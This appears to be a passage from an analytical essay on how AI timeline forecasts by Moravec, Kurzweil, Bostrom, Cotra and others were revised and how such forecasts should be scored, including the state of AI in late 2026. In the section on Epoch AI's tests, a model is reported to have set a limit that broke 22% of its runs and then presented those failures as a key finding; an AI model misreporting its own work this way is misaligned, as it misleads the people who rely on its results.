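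| Moravec: 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ | By 1997 | June 2002 | At least 4 years before |
| Kurzweil: 2 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁶ | 2005 | June 2013 | 8 years before |
| Bostrom: superintelligence by 2033 less than 50% likely | March 2008 | 2005, for his lower limit of 10¹⁴ | About 3 years after |
| Cotra: lifetime anchor from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ FLOP | 2020 | By spring 2022 | About 2 years before |
| Cotra: median from 2050 to 2040 | 2022 | By spring 2022, for 10²⁴ | Months after |

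The 1997 date for Moravec's second change comes from Bostrom's paper, which was written that December and cites a Moravec work from the same year for the figure of 10¹⁴. Using peak speeds instead of measured ones would make the 10¹³ crossing earlier, in November 2000, but still after that change. ASCI Red passed 10¹² at about the time Moravec was settling on 10¹⁴, but he had given up the 10¹² estimate years before.

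Moravec's reasons for the changes were also independent of AI's slow progress. Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a model by imagining that history had gone differently in some way the model ignores. If AI had advanced much faster in the 1990s, neurons in the brain would still be larger than those in the retina, so Moravec would have had the same argument for scaling up by volume. Nobody can know whether he would have looked for that argument if robots had been doing better. But the higher requirement made his forecast harder to meet, and he did not use it to push back the date when he expected the hardware to arrive.

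His switch from expensive machines to cheap ones changed his dates more. He had outside evidence for this switch too, since he could see that governments weren't paying for an AI supercomputer. By his own account, he gave up on an Apollo-style effort at the end of the 1970s, several years before the machine was due.

The later version of Moravec's forecast also made predictions that people could check along the way. If cheap computers were holding robots back, robots should have improved as soon as the computers did. Moravec reported that this happened in the 1990s, when the computing power available to robotics rose from 1 MIPS to 100 and robots began to drive long distances at speed. In 2004 he said the vehicles his company was building, which ran at about a billion operations per second, had roughly the brainpower of a guppy. These intermediate steps are the kind of content Lakatos asked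 for, but the guppy comparison is too vague to test because Moravec did not say what a guppy can do that a warehouse vehicle should be able to match.

His changes to the arrival date for intelligent machines are much harder to defend than his principled revisions to the compute estimates, because he mostly left them unexplained. He forecast smart machines by 2010, was giving later dates by the mid-1990s, and left out the old forecast when he described how his views had changed. He moved the date well before it passed, so he was not making excuses for a failed forecast, but he did not say what had changed his mind.

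### Kurzweil barely updated

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Armstrong and Sotala quote him calling this one of his "key (and consistent) predictions". He has not postponed the date, so the usual complaint about moved goalposts doesn't apply to him.

But consistency isn't always a good sign. Each year without human-level AI rules out some early dates, which makes the average of the remaining dates later unless good news moves it earlier. Kurzweil had bad news about the price of computing and good news about neural networks, and the two may have roughly cancelled out. It would be surprising if they had cancelled so exactly that the best estimate didn't move by even one year in 25 years.

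In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) checked a database of AI predictions that includes several by Kurzweil, and similarly noticed that his prediction stays much the same whether or not he mentions hardware. This supports the suspicion that his date never depended much on the hardware charts.

He changed the target from passing the Turing test to doing everything a human can do. The new target is harder, which makes the forecast more likely to fail. The change would become an excuse only if the broader prediction failed and he then said he had meant only the Turing test.

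### Bostrom clarified after the fact

Bostrom did not have to explain the absence of human-level AI when Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, because that was only the bottom of his range. Even the machine's full speed of 2.6 × 10¹⁴ would have removed only about 14% of his probability, if he considered every order of magnitude between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ equally likely. He had also warned that AI researchers might have to wait another decade for similar machines.

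He also did not raise his requirement to the 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second that he mentioned in the 2005 postscript. He had originally written that the requirement could not be much higher than 10¹⁷, so adopting the new figure just after the lower limit had passed would have looked suspicious. He could still have defended the change reasonably well, because the new figure came from a neuroscience project and was not a response to AI's failure to appear.

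His 2008 statement that superintelligence by 2033 was less than 50% likely is harder to defend, though the wording of the original paper is compatible with it. He made it about three years after the crossing, and the only relevant news he gave was that no major breakthrough seemed to have occurred. The statement also changed how readers should interpret the confidence of the original forecast, without making any new prediction.

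Bostrom's riskiest claim was that human-equivalent hardware would remove the cause of AI's past failure. In his 2005 and 2008 postscripts, he reported no breakthrough but did not consider whether he had identified the wrong cause. Both postscripts predate 2018, when the Summit supercomputer passed his upper limit for human-equivalent hardware. Adding the decade he allowed for access to such hardware gives 2028, which is probably the fairest deadline for the hardware part of his argument.

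### Cotra's weights and Yudkowsky's charge

Cotra came closest to saying in advance how her forecast should change. She published a probability for each anchor, so a reader can remove the requirements that developers have already passed and recalculate the date. She did some of this herself in 2020, when she ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP because training runs of that size had not produced transformative AI. This is the same reasoning as cutting off the lower half of the bell curve, but she applied it openly and before PaLM passed the unadjusted lifetime anchor.

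Ajeya Cotra's 2022 revision moved the date earlier, so it can't have been an attempt to give her forecast more time to come true. Faster progress in AI was good independent evidence for the change. She also lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, which changed the target, and she listed this among her reasons. Forecasters who change the target can keep their old and new forecasts comparable by also giving a new date for the old target.

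*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* makes a broader accusation, against the whole line of forecasters. In Yudkowsky's telling, Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a brain, someone else in about 2006 added up all the computation in evolution and got about 10⁴³ operations, and Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a brain-sized network. Each new forecaster says the previous one measured the wrong biological quantity and claims to have corrected the mistake. Yudkowsky grants that an argument sometimes has only one flaw and works once somebody fixes it. He thinks earlier failures should make people sceptical of the next attempt, but not certain that it will fail.

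No individual forecaster switched anchors to escape a failed forecast, but the charge of moving goalposts still deserves an answer because Lakatos also judged whole series of theories, not only the latest one. The timing looks bad, since Cotra's report appeared after supercomputers had passed most of the early estimates of the brain's speed. But forecasters had a strong independent reason to count training. By 2020, developers knew from their own bills that training a large network costs far more than running it once.

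The new version also implied that AI would keep becoming more capable as training runs grew. This could have been proved wrong within a few years, but so far it has held. Researchers who experimented with neural networks had reached the same conclusion without reference to brains, so only part of the credit belongs to biology. The switch from running to training was a progressive change, mostly because of what forecasters had learned from machine learning.

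Yudkowsky also has a fair point about wide probability distributions. In 1999, as a teenager, he predicted that AI would begin improving itself beyond human control in about 2020. He now values having been "plainly and simply wrong" in a way he could notice. A forecaster who responds to failure by widening the range around the same central date may never notice being wrong. This criticism doesn't apply to Cotra, who gave a wide range from the start and later moved its centre.

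### Has human-level AI always been thirty years away?

Yudkowsky also notes that Cotra's 2020 forecast had a median of 2050, thirty years ahead. He connects this with a rule he attributes to Charles Platt, the writer who profiled Moravec in 1995, that any AI forecast will put strong AI thirty years after the forecast is made. He traces the rule to Vinge's 1993 speech, but Vinge said only that, according to Platt, AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. Vinge then gave calendar dates, 2005 and 2030, so that nobody could accuse him of "relative-time ambiguity".

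The rule fits several of the best-known first forecasts remarkably well, but it doesn't fit what the same people said later.

| Forecaster | First forecast | Years ahead | Later forecast | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 2010, made in 1978 | 32 | About 2020 to 2048, made in 1998 | 22 to 50 |
| Vinge | By 2023, made in 1993 | 30 | By 2030, restated in 2010 | 20 |
| Kurzweil | 2029, made in 1999 | 30 | 2029, restated in 2024 | 5 |
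| Legg | 2025, made in about 2001 | 24 | 2028, made in 2023 | 5 |
| Cotra | 2050, made in 2020 | 30 | 2040, made in 2022 | 18 |

Moravec is the only one whose predicted dates moved later about as fast as time passed. Kurzweil's predicted wait shrank from thirty years to five because he kept the same date, and Cotra's shrank by twelve years over two years. Thirty years seems to be a common first forecast, but most of these forecasters did not keep repeating it. They are a few famous people who define AI differently, so larger collections of forecasts are a better test.

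Armstrong and Sotala analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range. The most common forecast was 16 to 25 years ahead, closer to twenty years than thirty, but only 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) fell in that range. Predictions made at about the same time often differed by fifty years.

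AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned version of the same collection. Its editors removed duplicates, survey results and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, then added some they thought were missing, leaving 65 predictions. For each, they recorded the earliest year by which the person's statement implied that AI was more likely than not. The median distance from the prediction to that year was 30 years, as in Platt's law. The distance hardly changed over time, with a correlation of only 0.13 between it and the year of the prediction.

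This is reasonable evidence that the typical public forecast has receded, but it is weaker than it looks. Most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so the number of years to the predicted date had little time to change. All six predictions made before 1980 were shorter than the 30-year median, which would happen only 1.6% of the time if they came from the same distribution as the rest. AI Impacts concludes that the earliest forecasters probably were more optimistic. People who had watched those forecasts fail were right to give longer ones.

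Among AI researchers, the median predicted date moved from 1988 for predictions made before 2000 to 2051 for later ones. Among futurists, it moved from 2031 to 2030. The earlier period includes only seven researchers and eight futurists, so neither comparison is reliable, but the futurists' dates show no sign of moving later.

Public predictions may also be a poor guide to what most researchers believed. In surveys, people from similar backgrounds gave dates roughly a decade later than those in public predictions. Someone who expects AI in the next twenty years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in two hundred.

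Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, which would suggest that expertise is useless here. Grace found that this result came from a spreadsheet error. They had used a column that recorded how people justified their predictions, not whether they were experts, and Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. In a corrected analysis, Armstrong found that 54% of predictions by researchers working on general AI were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else.

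They also found that 15 predictions that had already failed had looked about as many years ahead, with a similar spread, as the rest, and took this as a hint that newer forecasts might contain the same errors. This is weak evidence, because two people can both say "twenty years" for different reasons, and one can be right.

The data count against the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI.

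A forecast that always stays thirty years away can also be rational. Someone who thinks AI has about a one-in-thirty chance of arriving each year will always expect to wait about thirty years. That position is coherent for someone with no theory of what causes AI, but it is inconsistent with Moravec's and Cotra's theories, which imply that the chance rises as computing power grows. If their forecast dates had moved a year later every year while computers improved as expected, that would have been strong evidence against their theories.

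In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy replies that Cotra's method would also have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years. If so, the forecast date doesn't move later each year, and it matched Platt's law in 2020 by coincidence. Yudkowsky isn't persuaded, because someone looking back can choose from a thousand trends and find one that fits. He also suspects that the estimated rate of algorithmic progress could be adjusted to give whatever date felt right.

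He was right to distrust that number. But when forecasters replaced it with a measured rate, the date moved to around 2030, which broke the thirty-year pattern.

### Sceptics can move goalposts too

When a machine does something that sceptics had said would require real intelligence, they can either accept that the machine is intelligent or conclude that the task did not require intelligence. The second response is sometimes correct. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to think that a program able to beat the world chess champion would have to be good at many other things. Deep Blue was plainly good at nothing else, so people learned that chess was a poor test of intelligence and were justified in choosing another.

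The same questions apply to sceptics as to forecasters. A sceptic who stops treating chess as a test of intelligence should have evidence beyond the fact that a machine won, name the next test before a machine passes it, and accept that passing it would count as some evidence of progress. The complaint that sceptics keep raising the bar is fair only against those who won't do this.

Some sceptical arguments about AI contain no prediction that could fail. In John Searle's Chinese Room argument, a person who follows written rules can answer questions in Chinese without understanding the language, and Searle concludes that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either. Armstrong and Sotala note that even an AI that behaved exactly like a human would not affect this argument. Searle therefore isn't moving the goalposts if he keeps his view as machines improve, and he earns no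 credit as a forecaster if human-level AI arrives later than others predicted.

Armstrong and Sotala try to extract testable predictions from arguments like J. R. Lucas's claim that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain statement about itself, called its Gödel sentence. They replace this claim with the milder prediction that programmers of advanced AI will have trouble with self-reference. The prediction is more useful but also much easier to satisfy. A sceptic who adopted it only when the impossibility claim began to look weak would be moving the goalposts, as critics accuse Moravec of doing.

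In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) use the same tools to assess enthusiasts and sceptics. Their cases include the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched AI as a field, Kurzweil's predictions, Searle's argument and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI. They recommend more uncertainty for every kind of prediction, including claims that AI will not work.

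The reasoning about failed thresholds also applies to sceptics. A sceptic doesn't know how difficult a task has to be before only a general intelligence can do it. One surprise justifies raising their estimate of that difficulty a little, but after a long series of surprises, the sceptic should begin to doubt that the machines are succeeding by shortcuts every time.

Yudkowsky's own criticism of Cotra has a similar weakness, because it leaves her almost no way to be right. He argued that if AI arrived in 2040, it would come by a route she could not foresee, so her model would be wrong, and that if it arrived by a familiar route in 2025, her model would be wrong about the date. He did commit to one prediction, that estimates like hers would tend to be too late.

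Kurzweil's 2001 description of human-level intelligence included musical talent, responding to emotion and moving through the physical world. Someone who accepted that description at the time, and who says in 2026 that no machine has met all of it, has not raised the standard.

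## Would human-level AI in the late 2020s vindicate the early forecasts?

If human-level AI arrives in the late 2020s, the early forecasters will have been right that growing computing power would help produce it within a few decades, but they will deserve less credit for the exact dates. Cheap computers reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's power in the 2020s, but developers train today's AI on machines that cost about a million times as much as the cheap computer he had in mind. Kurzweil's date of 2029 may also turn out to be right, although cheap hardware is far behind his forecast and developers did not get their software by copying the brain.

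### AI at the end of 2026

AI is strongest at software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models can now complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate, and that this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Early that year, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the trend since 2019 implied tasks of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

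METR's figure of 27 hours is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human completion times could change METR's figures by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, giving a range of 12 to 62 hours, but hardly affected the doubling time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a more serious problem. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths implied by benchmarks are 33 times those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times Google's.

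Models also do worse at tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Epoch AI found a similar gap between benchmarks and real work. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, five points above the previous best. But the index combines many benchmarks to compare models with one another, not with people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI gave models its own employees' tasks, the leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, which caused 22% of its test runs to return no answer,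 and then reported these failures as a key finding. Epoch AI now uses AI for part of one task, making basic charts. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models, including Fable 5.2, still did not meet Epoch AI's standard for employees.

Evidence from inside Anthropic points to much faster change. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises METR's finding that the company's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. Because progress also depends on computing power, which AI has not multiplied in the same way, she estimates that AI must be speeding up researchers' work about tenfold. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lifland,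 Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the central finding. The finding is compatible with Epoch AI's results, though, because Epoch AI tested models working alone, while Anthropic's researchers can correct a model's mistakes. A model that does two-thirds of a task properly can't replace an expert but may save that expert a lot of time.

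| Forecaster | Target | Date given | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Reasoning far better than a human's | About 2038 | Met in some fields |
| Moravec | Robots that perceive and move about as well as people | About 2038 | Probably far from met |
| Kurzweil | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Met in some text tests; depends on the rules |
| Kurzweil | AI does everything any human can do | 2029 | Not met |
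| Legg | AI does the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | 50% by 2028 | Depends on how reliable it has to be |
| Cotra | AI changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did | 50% by 2050, later 2040 | Not met |

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI (artificial general intelligence, a rough synonym for human-level AI) or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" means that the model is excellent at some things and poor at others. Whether such a system counts as human-level depends on whether its strengths can make up for its weaknesses, a question most early forecasters did not address.

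METR and Epoch AI test software, so their results aren't evidence about robots. Moravec's forecast for robots can't fail until about 2038. But he also expected machines to develop roughly as animals had, with perception and movement coming before advanced reasoning, and Fable 5.2 has already solved two open problems in theoretical physics without having a body.

### Kurzweil's bet with Kapor

Kurzweil's Turing test forecast has the clearest rules. In 2002 he and the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass before the end of 2029. The money will go to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins and to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor does, according to *Bet 1* (2002). Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the procedure:

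1. Three judges each spend two hours in a text conversation with each of four candidates, one computer and three people. That makes 24 hours of interviews.
2. Each judge decides whether each candidate is human. The computer must fool at least two judges.
3. Each judge ranks the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the three people.

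The computer has to pass both the second and third steps, which would be demanding even for a perfect imitation. If all four candidates were equally convincing, the computer would have only a somewhat better than even chance of ranking high enough in any one trial. Each session includes at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass.

Models have already passed easier versions of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges talk for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to adopt a humanlike persona. Models have since passed in 15-minute conversations, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*.

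In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran games in Finnish that lasted 30 to 100 minutes, closer to the length the bet requires. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because its training data probably contained much less Finnish than English. But of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 picked the model as the human and 3 were undecided.

Although the games were long, judges asked only about five questions each, and they had to answer another judge's questions at the same time. With only 36 judges, the experiment could easily have missed a modest ability to spot the machine. Judges who relied on slang and grammar did worse than chance, while those who probed the known weaknesses of language models tended to do better. Kapor or his representative will help choose the bet's judges, who could prepare to probe those weaknesses and would have two hours to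 do so. The existing results suggest that Kurzweil is likely to win, but they don't settle the bet.

When some people announced in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, Kurzweil rejected the result instead of claiming an easy win. He expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

Winning would not show that human-level AI had arrived, although under the rules a pass counts as proof of human-level intelligence. ChatGPT 5.2 passed the Finnish test in May 2026, but stronger models still failed Epoch AI's work tasks in October. Text-based tests also leave out much of what people notice about each other. In the spoken tests in *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best system's English responses to be human 38% of the time, compared with 87% for real speakers. Those tests used older systems such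 as GPT-4o, so newer systems may do better.

### A million times the power at a million times the price

Moravec has a good claim to credit for tying AI progress to the power of researchers' computers, since progress sped up when those computers got faster. Hardware costing $1,000 also reached both of his later estimates of the brain's computing power by the dates he gave, reaching the higher one in the 2020s.

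However, nobody is building human-level AI on a $1,000 computer. On trend, the largest training run of 2026 uses about 10²⁷ FLOP. To finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a machine would need a speed of

10²⁷ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

This is about a million times Moravec's 10¹⁴. At the average price in late 2025, the chips would cost about $1.3 billion even if they always ran at peak speed, also about a million times his $1,000. He underestimated both the computing power developers would need and the amount they would pay for it, and the two errors cancel.

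If Moravec had known about training but still insisted on a $1,000 machine, his method would have given a much later date. If chips keep improving at the recent rate Epoch AI estimates, $1,000 will not buy enough computing power for this training run until about 2061. If algorithms also keep tripling in efficiency every year, the date is about 2035. Both dates may be too early, since training runs of this size have not yet produced human-level AI.

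### Does the route matter if the date is right?

Kurzweil expected the software to come mainly from neuroscience. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he argued that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and that scientists' ability to model the brain would follow. Developers instead trained neural networks on huge amounts of text, without a detailed model of the brain to copy.

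Suppose a woman predicts her brother will arrive at noon because his train is due then. The train breaks down, and he arrives at noon by car. Her prediction was right, but that is no reason to trust her about trains. She would deserve more credit if she had also known that he is always punctual and would find another way, because that reason still held when the train broke down.

Kurzweil had a reason of this second kind. He believed that rapidly growing computing power would make human-level software possible, and in 2001 he described training neural networks on the world's literature as another way to get it. He therefore deserves some credit, even though he preferred the wrong route. That credit does not extend to basing the AI date on when $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing, because $1,000 still does not buy that much.

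Cotra would have the reverse problem if transformative AI arrived in 2028, because her method would have done better than her date. Her original forecast gave transformative AI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2031. But if effective compute keeps growing at the recent rate, it should be between her short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors at the end of 2028. Arrival then would suggest that she had included a roughly correct compute requirement but given it too little weight, and had badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve.

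### Could a guess have done as well?

Platt's law is the rule that AI forecasters always predict human-level AI thirty years ahead. It would have given the same date as Kurzweil's calculations, so a correct date would be weak evidence that the calculations helped.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a less arbitrary baseline. After n years without success, it puts the chance of success within the next m years at

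m ÷ (n + m + 1).

Counting from the Dartmouth conference in 1956, the rule would have given human-level AI a 41% chance of arriving between 2000 and 2029, so it would be fairly unsurprising if a forecast of "by 2029" came true. But the same rule gives only about 4% to the five years from 2025 to 2029, and a forecaster who had singled out those years with high confidence would deserve credit. Kurzweil attached no probability to the date he forecast in 1999, so it is hard to say how much credit he would deserve.

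Legg took a clearer risk in 2009, when he gave a 90% probability that human-level AI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Laplace's rule would have given about 20% for that period. He will have done much better than this baseline if human-level AI arrives by 2036, but will have been badly overconfident otherwise.

Moravec gave so many dates that one of them was likely to look accurate. His work includes 2010, 2020, 2028, 2038 and 2048, so human-level AI arriving at any time between 2005 and 2053 would be within five years of one of them. The best match for the late 2020s is 2028, which may refer only to hardware. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 is also wide, though he set its end date from the start and that date is near.

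The early forecasts look better next to those of contemporaries who expected AI much later. In AI Impacts' collection, AI researchers' predictions from 2000 onwards had a median date of 2051. If human-level AI arrives in 2028, that median will be 23 years too late, while Kurzweil's forecast will be off by one year and Moravec's 1998 hope of "around 2020" by eight. Even in 2023, when language models were in wide use, Erdil's median forecast for AI that could do nearly all remote jobs was 40 years away.

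The hardware-based forecasts would not all count as separate successes, because they shared the same basic argument. Legg traced his date to Kurzweil's book, and Vinge judged in 2010 that hardware was on schedule by comparing it with Moravec's projection. The forecasters' agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached the 2020s independently.

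## How should forecasts tied to compute thresholds be scored?

A forecaster who ties AI to a compute threshold should give probabilities, define the terms before anyone knows the outcome, and be scored separately on the hardware, the computation required and the lag. Otherwise the score depends largely on who assigns it. Kurzweil concluded that 86% of his predictions for 2009 had come true or nearly so, while one group of volunteers put the figure at 30%.

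### Five grades for one book

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a year or two. He argued that he had made his predictions by decade, so a short delay did not matter.

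He defended a compute threshold similarly. He had predicted that a top supercomputer would run at 20 petaflops, or 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, by 2009. In 2010 he pointed out that IBM was already building such a machine and would start it up in 2012, so he was only a few years off. But the planned machine was nearly eight times as fast as the best one then running. The same error can be measured in years or in speed, and a grader who hasn't chosen between them in advance can make it look small or large.

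Kurzweil also interpreted his own predictions generously. He marked "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct by counting music players and cameras as portable computers.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong divided the book's predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". A second group of volunteers rated them separately. Armstrong had already graded ten randomly chosen predictions himself. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reproduces an earlier count by Kurzweil.

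| Grader | Predictions counted | True or nearly true | Partly or wholly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 108 | 94% | 6% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 | 86% | 14% |
| Armstrong | Sample of 10 | 50% | 40% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% |

Kurzweil had an obvious interest in a good grade, so the outside assessments deserve more trust. But the two groups of volunteers, who had no such interest, still differed by 12 percentage points. Many of the predictions were vague, and sympathetic readers are more likely to call a vague prediction true. Some volunteers may also not have known how common a new product had become.

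Even counting predictions requires judgement. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A scorer who counts these as two predictions gives him half credit, even though the first failed and the second only predicted that nothing would change.

Armstrong repeated the exercise for the book's predictions for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. Half of their ratings were a plain "false" and only about a quarter were favourable. To settle some disputes in advance, his instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers to judge whether each statement was true in 2019, ignoring the effects of COVID-19. This mattered because Kurzweil had expected most teaching and most meetings to take place remotely, which came true in 2020 for reasons unrelated to his argument.

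Armstrong also told the volunteers to ignore how trivial a prediction was. The prediction they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue. A forecaster can raise a simple hit rate by predicting the obvious, so the rate means little unless it is compared with what other people would have predicted.

More specific predictions reduce these problems but don't remove them. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the following year and grades them in the next edition. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if partial hits count as misses, 57% if they count as half a hit and 67% if they count as full hits.

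### Grading the pace instead of the date

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) scored numerical predictions from *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario for how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. The predictions covered computing power, revenue and test scores. For each one, the graders compared the actual pace of progress with the pace in the scenario. A pace of 1 means progress was on schedule, and a pace of 0.5 means it took twice as long as predicted. The graders put the overall pace at about 0.65.

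That figure depends on how the group averaged the predictions. Grouping them into categories and averaging the categories gave 58% to 66%, depending on the method. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These were higher because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly growing on schedule. The group preferred the category average because its main uncertainty was about what a given amount of computing power could do. This is a sensible reason, but a forecaster should choose the weights when making the forecast, before anyone knows which choice will give it a higher score.

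The grade for METR's task lengths varied even more. Progress ran at 0.66 times the predicted pace when measured against the curve the forecasters published, which contained an error, and at 1.04 times when measured against the corrected curve their model implied. The official grade should use the published curve, since that was the forecast people saw. The corrected curve is more useful for deciding what to believe next, and the forecasters were right to report both results.

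When the group graded its predictions again in 2026, it put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. It had dropped some expired predictions about benchmarks and computing power, so faster progress accounts for only part of the rise.

A pace score lets forecasters revise their predictions long before the final date. At 65% of the predicted pace, the rapid development that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But this calculation assumes that the scenario gets the steps and their order right and is wrong only about speed.

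### Cotra's inputs against a tournament's

When a forecast has several inputs, graders can check those as well as its final date. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model.

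| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Computation that $1 buys | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2024 |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Spending on that run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Better algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
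| Chance of enough computation for transformative AI by 2050 | 46% | 20% |

Using the superforecasters' inputs moved the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090. If transformative AI arrives in the next few years, scoring only the date will favour Cotra, but scoring each input separately gives a more mixed result. By 2023, a dollar already bought more computation than either side had forecast, so Cotra's higher figure was closer. A year before the superforecasters' deadline, the largest training run had also cost more than the $35 million they forecast, though still far less than Cotra's $1 billion.

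The superforecasters were badly wrong about spending, but they forecast algorithmic progress better than Cotra did. They expected the compute requirement to halve every 1.6 years. At the threefold yearly gain that Epoch AI later measured, it halves about every seven and a half months, which is faster than either side expected but closer to the superforecasters' figure. Algorithmic progress was the input that mattered most, and Crox's report card identified it as the largest error in Davidson's version of the model.

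The comparison is rough because the two sides answered different questions. Tournament forecasters predicted a chip's retail price at launch, while Cotra assumed that large companies pay a half or a third of that. The tournament's question about algorithms concerned only an image classifier, not transformative AI.

### Two rules that reward honesty

If a computer passes the Turing test in 2033 instead of 2029, Kurzweil will lose his bet with Kapor. But he argued, reasonably, that his view of the future would still be "essentially correct", because his critics expected the wait to last centuries. A forecaster who spreads probability over many years gets credit for a near miss without arguing for it afterwards. Those probabilities still have to be turned into a score.

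The score should be proper, meaning that forecasters can expect their best result only by reporting what they really believe. Many obvious scores fail this test. Suppose someone thinks an event is 60% likely and the penalty is simply the distance between the stated probability, p, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

0.6 × (1 − p) + 0.4 × p = 0.6 − 0.2p,

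which is lowest when p is 1. The forecaster does best by claiming to be certain.

The Brier score fixes this by squaring the distance between the forecast and the outcome. The expected penalty becomes 0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p², which is lowest at p = 0.6. Lower Brier scores are better, and 1 is the worst possible for a single yes-or-no question.

The logarithmic score, which is also proper, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For a yes-or-no question, a perfect score is 0, and worse scores are more negative.

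The Brier and log scores treat confident mistakes differently. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in the tournament had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, which look similarly bad. Their log scores are −3.8 and −2.5, a gap of 1.3, because the experts thought the outcome 3.7 times as likely.

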